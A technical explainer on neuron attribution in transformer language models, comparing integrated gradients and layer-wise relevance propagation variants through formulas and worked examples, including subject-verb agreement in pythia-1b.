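# Why integrated gradients and relevance propagation can select the same neurons in a transformer

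## Neurons, attribution scores and the question

Integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for estimating how much each part of a neural network contributed to a particular output. IG averages the output's gradient, its rate of change, along a path from a reference state to the actual one. LRP starts from the output and passes shares of it backward, layer by layer, under fixed rules. Researchers first used both methods to find which input pixels or words a prediction depended on, and later applied them to the units inside language models. In language models, they usually rank every neuron by its score and take the top fifty or the top thousand as candidates for closer study.

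Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* with the pair *The key to the cabinet is* and *The keys to the cabinet are*. The prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The verb comes four words later, right after *cabinet*, which is singular in both. To get both verbs right, a model has to carry the subject's number past *cabinet*.

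### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 2,048 numbers in pythia-1b, the open model with about a billion parameters that Yao and colleagues studied most closely. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after a layer as the stream before it plus the outputs of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax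 function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each attention block consists of several heads. At a given position, a head computes a vector from that position and from each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the stream. To get the weights, it compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each of these positions and puts the results through a softmax. The grammatical number of *key* can therefore reach the end of the prompt only through attention, and in the fully trained pythia-1b it does so mostly through a single head. When Yao and colleagues replaced that head's output with its average value, the model's preference for the right verb fell by 67 percent.

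Before each block the model also rescales the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on every coordinate, so a change in one coordinate slightly alters all the others. Relevance propagation simplifies the operation by treating the divisor as a constant, which makes it linear apart from the offset.

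The MLP works on one position at a time, and it contains the neurons. In a plain MLP each neuron has a vector of input weights *k* and an output vector *w*. Given the rescaled stream *x*, the neuron takes the value

n = φ(k · x)

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and it adds n times *w* to the residual stream. The MLP's whole output is the sum of these additions over all its neurons. Pythia models use the function GELU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and approaches the input itself for large positive ones.

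Llama 3 and many other recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights, *g* for the "gate" and *u* for the "up" projection:

n = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function of z, and its curve is much like GELU's. A gated neuron's value is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input, so any method that divides credit among inputs needs a rule for dividing it between the two factors.

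### Neurons and weight rows

A neuron is one number inside the MLP, taken after the nonlinearity (and any gating) and before the down-projection, the final matrix that turns all these numbers into the MLP's output. The same neuron has a different value at each token, so Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two token positions as two separate nodes.

One reason to measure at the neurons, and not one step later at the MLP output, is that neurons form a "privileged basis". Ferrando and colleagues note that the coordinates of such a basis are more likely to be meaningful individually. Between two linear maps, a researcher could rotate the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the network's output, so no single coordinate there is special. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. On agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and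 colleagues found that sets of neurons that controlled the behaviour were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates that did the same.

Some studies define "neuron" differently. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) rank "neuron-rows". Each is a row of the weight matrix W in a linear layer y = Wx + b, and holds the weights that produce one coordinate of y. The researchers silence a row by setting it and its bias to zero. Their ranking pools rows from every linear layer in the transformer blocks: the four attention projections and the MLP's gate, up and down matrices.

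Weight rows and neurons do not match one to one. In a gated MLP, each neuron has a gate row and an up row, and zeroing either one sets the neuron's activation to zero. Each row of the down-projection produces one coordinate of the MLP's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes, and attention rows have no corresponding neuron. This mismatch can distort a count of agreements between IG and LRP. If IG ranks a neuron's gate row highly and LRP ranks its up row highly, comparing rows would count this as a disagreement, even though zeroing either row silences the same neuron. Such cases are plausible because 77.6 percent of the rows that LRP placed in its top 1 percent on Llama 3.1 8B were gate or up rows.

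### Scoring a neuron

An attribution score is a number stating how much a component contributed to a chosen output. It needs two choices before any computation starts.

One is the target metric, the single number to explain. For the running pair, the natural metric is the logit of *is* minus the logit of *are* at the position of *cabinet*. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, including a constant added to all logits, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Yao and colleagues use the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verbs, which is the same quantity because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, and that sum cancels in the difference. On their 192 test pairs, the fully trained pythia-1b had an average gap of 3.48 in favour of the right verb, or odds of about 32 to 1.

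The other choice is the baseline, the reference value against which to measure the neuron's contribution. It can be the neuron's counterfactual value, which is its value on the other prompt of the pair. This requires prompts that line up token by token, so Yao and colleagues built their pairs from nouns that are single tokens in both singular and plural. The baseline can also be zero or the neuron's average over a dataset. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero can push a model into states it never reaches on real text. Zeroing a weight row amounts to using a zero baseline at every position at once.

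The choice of baseline changes what a score means. A neuron that responds to nouns in general and has the same value on *key* and *keys* scores zero against the counterfactual baseline, however strongly the metric depends on it, because there is no difference to attribute. It may still score high against a baseline of zero. In pythia-1b, the choice hardly affected which neurons were selected. Yao and colleagues computed scores under both baselines with RelP, a patching form of relevance propagation. The top 50 neurons were in the same order, and the two top-1,024 lists shared 944 neurons.

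With the metric and the baseline fixed, one can measure a contribution directly. Let a be the neuron's actual value on *The key to the cabinet* and b its baseline value. Write m(a) for the metric in the ordinary run and m(b) for the metric when the researcher overwrites the neuron with b and lets the model recompute everything downstream. The patching effect is the change:

patching effect = m(b) − m(a)

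Removing the contribution of a neuron that supports *is* lowers the metric, so the neuron's effect is negative. The procedure is called activation patching.

The cheap substitute uses calculus. If the metric were a straight line in the neuron's value, its slope at a, written m′(a), would be enough to predict m at any other value. That gives the score known as gradient × activation:

gradient × activation = (a − b) × m′(a)

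With a zero baseline, this reduces to a × m′(a), hence the name. With a counterfactual baseline, it is usually called attribution patching. The score approximates m(a) − m(b), which is the patching effect with its sign reversed. Some papers reverse the subtraction. For example, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) subtracts the clean activation from the corrupted one, so its score approximates the patching effect itself. The size of the score is the same under either convention.

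A hypothetical neuron shows how the approximation fails. The metric depends on the neuron's activation as m(a) = a², with an actual value of 2 and a baseline of 0.5. Replacing the actual value with the baseline lowers the metric from 4 to 0.25, a drop of 3.75. The slope at 2 is 4, so gradient × activation gives 1.5 × 4 = 6. This estimate is 2.25 too high because it uses the slope at 2, and the slope decreases as the activation falls to the baseline. The metric's curvature accounts for all of this error. For real components, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant curvature term and a smaller remainder.

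### Why researchers accept estimates

Exact patching is slow because it requires a separate intervention for each component on every prompt (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 neurons in total, and each neuron takes a value at every token. For the five tokens of *The key to the cabinet*, one could patch 655,360 values.

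Yao and colleagues report that measuring the effect of a single intervention over an evaluation set took one to two seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, testing every neuron of pythia-1b individually, at one token position, would take between 36 and 73 hours. Scoring all of them with RelP on 400 training examples took about 40 seconds, and IG took about two minutes.

Pythia-1b is also small. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the top 0.1 percent of neurons in each of six models, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model, which implies totals of roughly 1.3 to 2.5 million. *AtP* (2024) refers to billions of nodes or more in state-of-the-art models. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of the number of nodes.

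Fast estimates are of little use if they rank the wrong neurons highest, and IG and RelP are two attempts to improve them. Both keep the distance from the baseline in gradient × activation and replace the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the IG variant as averaging the gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual value, and RelP as using a signal propagated back from the output in a single pass according to relevance rules.

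### The puzzle

Yao and colleagues found that IG and RelP shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b. Eswar and colleagues looked for the weight rows behind refusals in four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Of all the rows that either IG or LRP ranked in its top 1 percent, only 3 to 6 percent were on both lists.

It is unsettled whether the two methods measure the same quantity. The experiments use different models, behaviours and versions of relevance propagation, and they count different units, so the low figure does not refute the high one. The high figure alone does not prove much either, because two scores that measure different things could still rank the same neurons highest if a few dozen neurons dominate a behaviour strongly enough.

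## What integrated gradients computes for a neuron

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope in gradient × activation with the average slope between the baseline and the actual value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to score a network's inputs. When we use it to score a neuron, the meaning of the score depends on whether we move the input, the neuron alone, or the neuron together with the rest of its layer from the baseline to the actual value.

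### The original method

Let F be the network's output, x the actual input and r a baseline input, such as a black image or a set of zero embeddings. The input moves along the straight line r + t(x − r) as t goes from 0 to 1. The score of input coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

The integral is the average gradient over the path. In practice a Riemann sum stands in for it, which averages the gradient at n equally spaced points:

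IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + (k/n)(x − r)), for k = 1, …, n

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate averaging the gradient with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × activation is also zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of x = 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

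With many inputs, the scores add up to F(x) − F(r), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, F changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change in F, and the integral of each term is the score for one input.

### Guarantees for inputs and for neurons

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms, including implementation invariance, which is especially relevant to the comparison with relevance propagation. It requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. IG satisfies this axiom because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds that scores could otherwise reflect details of the architecture.

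The 2017 paper illustrates the axiom with two small networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

A and B compute the same function, because the expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only where x₁ is below 1, and both networks output zero there. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1, and IG with a baseline of zero assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in either network. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference, give the inputs different scores in the two networks.

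A hidden neuron is part of a network's implementation. On this input, the neuron ReLU(x₁) in network A has the value 3, while the neuron that replaces it in network B, ReLU(x₁ − 1), has the value 2. Implementation invariance does not determine what score either neuron should get, because it only compares scores for the inputs, which the two networks share.

The uniqueness results are also about inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which shows that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and a rule that irrelevant inputs score zero. They prove that, among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extended IG to hidden neurons and stated that they had no such theorem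 for the extension.

Treating a hidden layer as the input and the rest of the network as the function restores the axioms. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, does this and also requires that scores behave sensibly when the layer's coordinates are rotated, which singles out the straight path. The post justifies this requirement by noting that hidden layers have no obvious privileged basis, but that argument is weaker for MLP neurons, which do have one. The baseline also becomes harder to choose. If every neuron in a layer takes its average value over a dataset, the neurons in the next layer generally do not take theirs, so scores computed layer by layer against average baselines need not add up across layers.

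### Three versions for neurons

Arora and colleagues distinguish three ways researchers have applied IG to neurons. We write y(t) for the neuron's value when the input has moved a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the actual input, and s(t) for the metric's slope with respect to the neuron at that point.

**Conductance** moves the input and follows the credit that flows through the neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues defined it by splitting each input's IG score with the chain rule and then summing over inputs:

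conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dt

This looks expensive, because it involves the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ is simply the rate at which the neuron's value changes along the path. The formula shrinks to

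conductance = ∫₀¹ s(t) × y′(t) dt ≈ Σₖ s(k/n) × [y(k/n) − y((k−1)/n)]

so it is enough to record the neuron's value and slope at each step. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) used this form to find important neurons in a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a document together and scores their match.

Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the conductances of the neurons in a hidden layer add up to the change in the output. But in a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP, so the conductances of one MLP's neurons add up only to the part of the change that passes through that MLP.

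**IG-inputs** also moves the input, but averages the slope first and multiplies by the neuron's total change afterwards:

IG-inputs = [y(1) − y(0)] × ∫₀¹ s(t) dt

Arora and colleagues trace this version to a 2024 paper by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov. They call its path integral misspecified, but a reasonable approximation to conductance when the neuron changes at a roughly constant rate. The two differ by exactly the covariance, along the path, between the slope and the neuron's rate of change. IG-inputs therefore scores a neuron too low if the neuron changes mostly where the metric is sensitive to it. In an extreme case, a neuron has the same value on both prompts but rises and falls in between, so IG-inputs gives it zero even though its conductance can be large.

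For *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet*, the intermediate inputs are blends of the embeddings of *key* and *keys*, which don't correspond to any word. Conductance and IG-inputs therefore both depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur in real text.

**IG-activations** leaves the input alone. The model runs on the actual prompt, and the researcher moves the neuron itself in a straight line from its baseline value b to its actual value a:

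IG-activations = (a − b) × ∫₀¹ m′(b + t(a − b)) dt

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed this version, and Arora and colleagues adopted it for their comparison with RelP. The formula leaves open whether the other neurons in the layer stay at their actual values or all move with this neuron from baseline to actual.

The versions give different results for the hidden neurons of networks A and B. Each pair below lists the neuron fed by x₁ first and the neuron ReLU(x₂) second. The output changes by 1 in every case.

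| Version | Scores in A | Sum | Scores in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG-activations, whole layer moves | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| IG-activations, one neuron moves | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |

IG-inputs does not satisfy completeness in network B because the neuron ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the path, but the slope is averaged over the whole path. Moving the whole layer satisfies completeness but gives the neuron fed by x₁ a score of 1.5 in one network and 2 in the other. So two studies that both report "integrated gradients" for neurons may have computed different quantities.

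### One neuron or the whole layer

When a neuron moves alone, IG-activations has a simple meaning. Everything upstream keeps the value it has on the actual prompt, everything downstream is free to respond, and the metric becomes a function m of one variable. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

(a − b) × ∫₀¹ m′(b + t(a − b)) dt = m(a) − m(b)

The right-hand side is the patching effect with its sign reversed. For the earlier neuron with m(a) = a², a baseline of 0.5 and an actual value of 2, the average slope along the path is 2.5. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 1.5 gives the true drop in m, 3.75, whereas gradient × activation gave 6.

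Because of this equality, this version of IG is also no use as a shortcut for patching. Patching one neuron takes a single forward pass and gives the exact effect, whereas ten steps of IG take ten forward and backward passes and give an approximation. A commenter on Apollo's post asked whether IG was slower than ablation, and the reply acknowledged that it is for a single interaction. IG saves time only when one set of passes gives attributions for many neurons.

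For that, the neurons have to move together. Let the vectors **a** and **b** hold the actual and baseline values of a whole layer. Neuron j then gets

scoreⱼ = (aⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂aⱼ (**b** + t(**a** − **b**)) dt

and by completeness the scores add up to m(**a**) − m(**b**), the effect of patching the entire layer at once. An individual score is now a share of that joint effect, and it need not match what happens when one patches the neuron by itself.

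The difference is clear when two neurons are redundant. Suppose the metric is min(1, g + u), where g and u are now the values of two neurons, both equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Either neuron alone brings the metric to its cap.

- If only g moves, from 0 to 1, the sum g + u goes from 1 to 2. The metric stays at 1 throughout, the slope is zero, and g scores 0. By symmetry so does u. Patching agrees, since removing either neuron changes nothing.
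- If both move together, the sum is 2t. The metric rises until t = 0.5 and is flat afterwards, so the average slope for each neuron is 0.5. Each scores 0.5, and together they account for the whole output of 1.

Relevance propagation also gives 0.5 to each if it passes relevance through the cap in proportion to the two values.

The opposite case is a metric that needs both neurons, such as the product g × u. Moving either one alone now gives it a score of 1, because removing it destroys the whole output. Moving both together again gives 0.5 each. So the joint version returns the same scores for two neurons that can replace each other and for two that cannot work apart. If the metric is at most quadratic in the layer's activations, the two versions differ by

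score alone − score together = ½ × Σₖ (aⱼ − bⱼ)(aₖ − bₖ) × ∂²m/∂aⱼ∂aₖ

where the sum runs over every other neuron k in the layer. The versions agree for a neuron whose interactions with the rest of its layer are zero or cancel out.

Marks and colleagues define their target as the effect of patching a single node, and Arora and colleagues also write their formula for one neuron. But in practice, the method probably moves a whole MLP layer at each step and computes all the layer's gradients at once. Marks and colleagues say the computation can run in parallel for any number of nodes that do not depend on one another, which is true of neurons in the same MLP layer. They also say the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. If each neuron moved alone, it would grow with the number of neurons too. Moving a layer at a time on pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, ten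 steps would take 160 forward and backward passes per prompt pair, compared with 655,360 patches to patch each neuron separately for a five-token prompt.

The researchers use the resulting scores, which are shares of a joint effect, as estimates of individual effects. This seems to have done little harm on Pythia-70M, since Marks and colleagues found that the scores tracked exact patching effects more closely than attribution patching did. Their nodes were mostly features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into more interpretable directions), so the result may not hold for neurons, which could overlap more.

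People disagree about whether the scores should add up. One commenter on Apollo's post saw no need for completeness and doubted that any sensible method could deliver it. Someone replied that scores without a fixed total hardly count as attributions. In the min(1, g + u) case, the answer depends on what the scores are for. The zeros are the right scores for someone about to delete one neuron, but using them to find all the neurons that carry a behaviour would miss both.

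Even with a fixed total, the split between inputs is partly a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) give the example min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. IG credits x₁ with the whole output because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

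### Error from using few steps

All of this assumes an exact integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Studies of neurons in language models use fewer steps, such as 8, 10 or 16. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both used 10.

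This causes little error when the metric is smooth. For the earlier neuron with m(a) = a², the formula of Arora and colleagues, whose n points end at the actual value, gives an estimate of 3.75 + 2.25/n. One step gives 6, the same as gradient × activation. Eight steps give 4.03, ten give 3.98 and sixteen give 3.89, so the error at ten steps is 6 percent. The formula that Marks and colleagues print starts at the baseline and stops one step short of the actual value, so its estimate is too low, about 3.53 with ten steps. Using the midpoint of each step would give the exact value, 3.75, with any number of steps, because the slope of m changes linearly with a.

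Sharp bends in the metric cause larger errors. Suppose the metric rises by 1 within a stretch that covers 5 percent of the path and is flat everywhere else. The slope in that stretch is 20 per unit of t. Ten points lie 10 percent apart, so at most one can land there, and the estimate is 2 if one does and 0 otherwise, when the correct value is 1. With eight steps the estimate is 2.5 or 0, and with sixteen it is 1.25 or 0. Such an error can move a neuron into or out of a top-50 list. Arora and colleagues give the imprecision of numerical estimates as one reason for trying RelP, which needs no integral.

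Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness as a check by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the output and taking more steps if they disagree. In the min(1, g + u) example with both neurons moving, ten steps that end at the actual values give each neuron 0.4, counting the slope at the bend as zero, so the total is 0.8 instead of 1. For a real layer, the check takes one extra forward pass with the whole layer at its baseline. It can miss errors in individual neurons' scores that cancel in the sum.

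More integration steps do not help when the score and the effect of the intervention are different quantities. Shrikumar and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits, reset the 10 percent of neurons in a layer that were furthest from their baseline values, and compared the change in the output with the summed conductances of those neurons. In the first convolutional layer, the mean absolute error was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100, so numerical integration can explain almost none of it. The conductances of a full layer add up to the effect of resetting the whole layer, but this does not hold for a tenth of the layer.

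## What relevance propagation computes for a neuron

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) introduced relevance propagation for image classifiers. At each step of the backward pass, a unit divides its relevance, which is its share of the target metric, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In a language model, a neuron's score is the relevance it holds when the pass reaches its layer. A single pass therefore scores every neuron, without the averaging over a path that integrated gradients requires.

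### The epsilon rule

Let unit j have inputs xᵢ, weights wⱼᵢ and a bias bⱼ. Before applying its activation function, it computes the pre-activation zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. If the unit holds relevance Rⱼ, then input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ

If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from each. The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero and absorbs a negligible amount of relevance.

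A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the rule at work:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units equal 3 and 4, and the output is 2. With ε = 0, relevance propagates back as follows.

- The output starts with relevance 2. Its inputs contributed 6 and −4, so h₁ receives 6/2 × 2 = 6 and h₂ receives −4/2 × 2 = −4.
- The pre-activation of h₁ is 3, made up of 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. It passes 4/3 × 6 = 8 to x₁ and −1/3 × 6 = −2 to x₂.
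- The pre-activation of h₂ is 4, with 2 from each input, so it passes −2 to each.
- In total, x₁ receives 6 and x₂ receives −4.

The scores add up to 2 in every layer, a property Bach and colleagues call conservation. It corresponds to completeness in IG, except that the total is the output itself rather than its change from a baseline.

Biases also receive a share of the output. If h₂ had a bias of 1, its value would be 5 and the output would be 1. The inputs would still receive 6 and −4, which add up to 2, and the bias would receive the remaining −1. The neurons' scores would then no longer add up to the output unless we counted the bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1.

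Different sets of scores can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example, it would give h₁ and h₂ relevances of 1.2 and 0.8, which also add up to 2, although h₂ lowers the output. They reject the rule as unrealistic for many classification problems because it gives every input's relevance the same sign as the prediction.

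### Relevance as a modified gradient

The epsilon rule looks unlike a gradient, but a change of variables turns it into one. Write each unit's relevance as its value times a coefficient, R = a × ρ. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, call ρ the propagation coefficient. A unit with activation function f has the value f(zⱼ) and therefore the relevance f(zⱼ) × ρⱼ. Putting this into the epsilon rule, dividing by xᵢ and setting ε to zero gives

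ρᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × [f(zⱼ) / zⱼ] × ρⱼ

Ordinary backpropagation uses the same formula with the derivative f′(zⱼ) in the brackets. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that epsilon-rule LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of each activation function's output to its input replaces the function's derivative. A programmer can implement epsilon-rule LRP by overriding only the gradient of the activation function.

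For ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Relevance in a pure ReLU network is therefore gradient × activation with a zero baseline. In the small network, y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ near the chosen input, and multiplying the slopes by the inputs gives 6 and −4 again.

For other functions, the two differ. If f(0) = 0, the ratio f(z)/z is the average slope of f between 0 and z, so LRP averages slopes much as IG does, but separately at each activation function instead of along one path for the whole model. If f(0) is not zero, the ratio can become very large when z is near 0. At z = 0.01, a sigmoid outputs about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoid and softplus activations, and they suspect these large ratios are the reason. GELU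 and SiLU both equal zero at z = 0, so they avoid the problem.

The modified gradient can give nonzero scores to two redundant neurons, as when the metric is min(1, g + u) and g = u = 1. If we treat the cap as an activation function, its input is 2 and its output is 1. Its derivative there is 0, so gradient × activation gives both neurons 0. LRP instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is 1/2, so each neuron scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and the scores add up to the output of 1. But this holds only if the cap is a single function. The same metric can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − g − u), where the ReLU outputs 0 and so passes back no relevance. Both neurons then score 0, and the constant 1 receives all the relevance.

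For a neuron in a language model, the general form of the score is

RelP = (a − b) × ρ

where a and b are again the actual and baseline values. Only the operations between the neuron and the output affect ρ. The neuron's own activation function, and the gate if it has one, come before the point at which we measure it, so the rules for them matter only to neurons in earlier layers. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, accordingly describe RelP and AttnLRP, the other main version for transformers, as gradient × activation with manual changes to the backward pass.

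### Rules for a transformer

The result of Ancona and colleagues covers networks without multiplicative units, but a transformer has many such units in its normalisation, attention and gated MLPs. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (*AttnLRP*, 2024) and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues handle most of these operations the same way but treat attention differently.

| Operation | RelP | AttnLRP |
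|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | Constant divisor | Constant divisor |
| GELU, SiLU | Constant ratio of output to input | Constant ratio of output to input |
| Attention weights × values | All relevance to the values | Half to the weights, half to the values |
| Softmax | No relevance arrives | Part passes through, a bias term absorbs the rest |
| Queries × keys | No relevance arrives | Half to each |
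| Gate × up projection | Half to each | Half to each |

**Normalisation.** Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, 1 and 7. Their root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns 0.2 and 1.4. If the metric is the second output, gradient × activation gives the coordinates −0.028 and 0.028, which add up to zero. The sum is zero for any vector, because scaling all the coordinates by the same positive factor leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, so the slope in the direction of the vector is zero. Real models add a small constant under the square root, but this makes little difference. With a variance of 1 and the usual constant of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance would get through a LayerNorm.

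Both versions of LRP therefore treat the divisor as a constant. In the example, the coordinates then receive 0 and 1.4, and no relevance is lost. But the scores leave out a real effect, because raising the first coordinate increases the divisor and lowers the second output.

**Activation functions.** Like SiLU, GELU multiplies z by a function of z, which for GELU is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. RelP computes this second factor in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. This is equivalent to replacing the derivative with the ratio of output to input. A unit then passes on all the relevance it receives, hence the name "identity rule". Using the ratio can change a score's sign. At z = −2, the slope of SiLU is about −0.09, because the curve has a shallow dip below zero, while the ratio is about 0.12. An earlier neuron that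 acts through this unit therefore gets opposite signs from the two methods.

Linear layers use the epsilon rule, or the same rule with ε set to zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also list a "gamma rule", which favours positive contributions over negative ones. Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule only in vision transformers, where the scores were visibly noisy without it.

Suppose an attention head attends to two positions with scores of 1.39 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In one coordinate, the values at those positions are 3 and 1, so the head's output is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Suppose the relevance of that output is also 2.6.

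RelP freezes the attention weights, so the head becomes a fixed weighted sum and the two values receive 2.4 and 0.2. Queries and keys receive nothing, so a neuron gets no credit for influencing which words a head attends to. This omission may matter little on that pair of prompts if the head that carries the subject's number attends to *key* and *keys* equally strongly. It would matter more for a behaviour in which the two prompts make heads attend to different words. It also rules out comparisons like that of Eswar and colleagues, who ranked rows of the query and key projections along with the rest, because those rows would all score zero.

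AttnLRP sends half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. The values receive 1.2 and 0.1, and so do the weights. To carry the weights' share back through the softmax, AttnLRP uses

relevance of attention score i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where xᵢ is the attention score, sᵢ the weight that the softmax returns, and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight. In the example, the first attention score receives 1.39 × (1.2 − 0.8 × 1.3) ≈ 0.22 and the second receives 0. A bias term absorbs the other 1.08. The relevance that does get through then divides equally between queries and keys.

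Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. Even when all attention scores are zero, the softmax gives each of N positions a weight of 1/N, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. A bias term represents that part. Ali and colleagues, who proposed freezing the attention weights in a 2022 paper, argued for strict conservation instead. Achtibat and colleagues reply that freezing the weights does not address how to propagate relevance through a nonlinear operation, and that most attempts to force conservation on the softmax can be numerically unstable.

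This disagreement can change which neurons rank highest. For a neuron at *key* whose information reaches the end of the prompt only through the values of one head, the AttnLRP score is half the RelP score, plus whatever arrives through queries and keys. A neuron at the final position in the last layer affects the output without going through any head, so its score is the same under both versions. AttnLRP can therefore rank late neurons higher relative to early ones. A comparison between IG and "LRP" is incomplete unless it specifies the attention rule.

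### The half rule

Once SiLU's logistic factor is a constant s, the value of a gated neuron becomes

n = s × (g · x) × (u · x)

To see how much relevance the inputs would receive without a special rule, Arora and colleagues multiply the gradient by the input. By the product rule, the gradient with respect to x is

s × [(u · x) g + (g · x) u]

and taking the dot product with x gives

s × [(u · x)(g · x) + (g · x)(u · x)] = 2n

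The inputs together receive twice the neuron's relevance. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, because removing either one would make the product zero. Arora and colleagues reach the same result from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The neuron n is homogeneous of degree 2 (doubling x multiplies n by four), so the inputs times their gradients always add up to twice the output.

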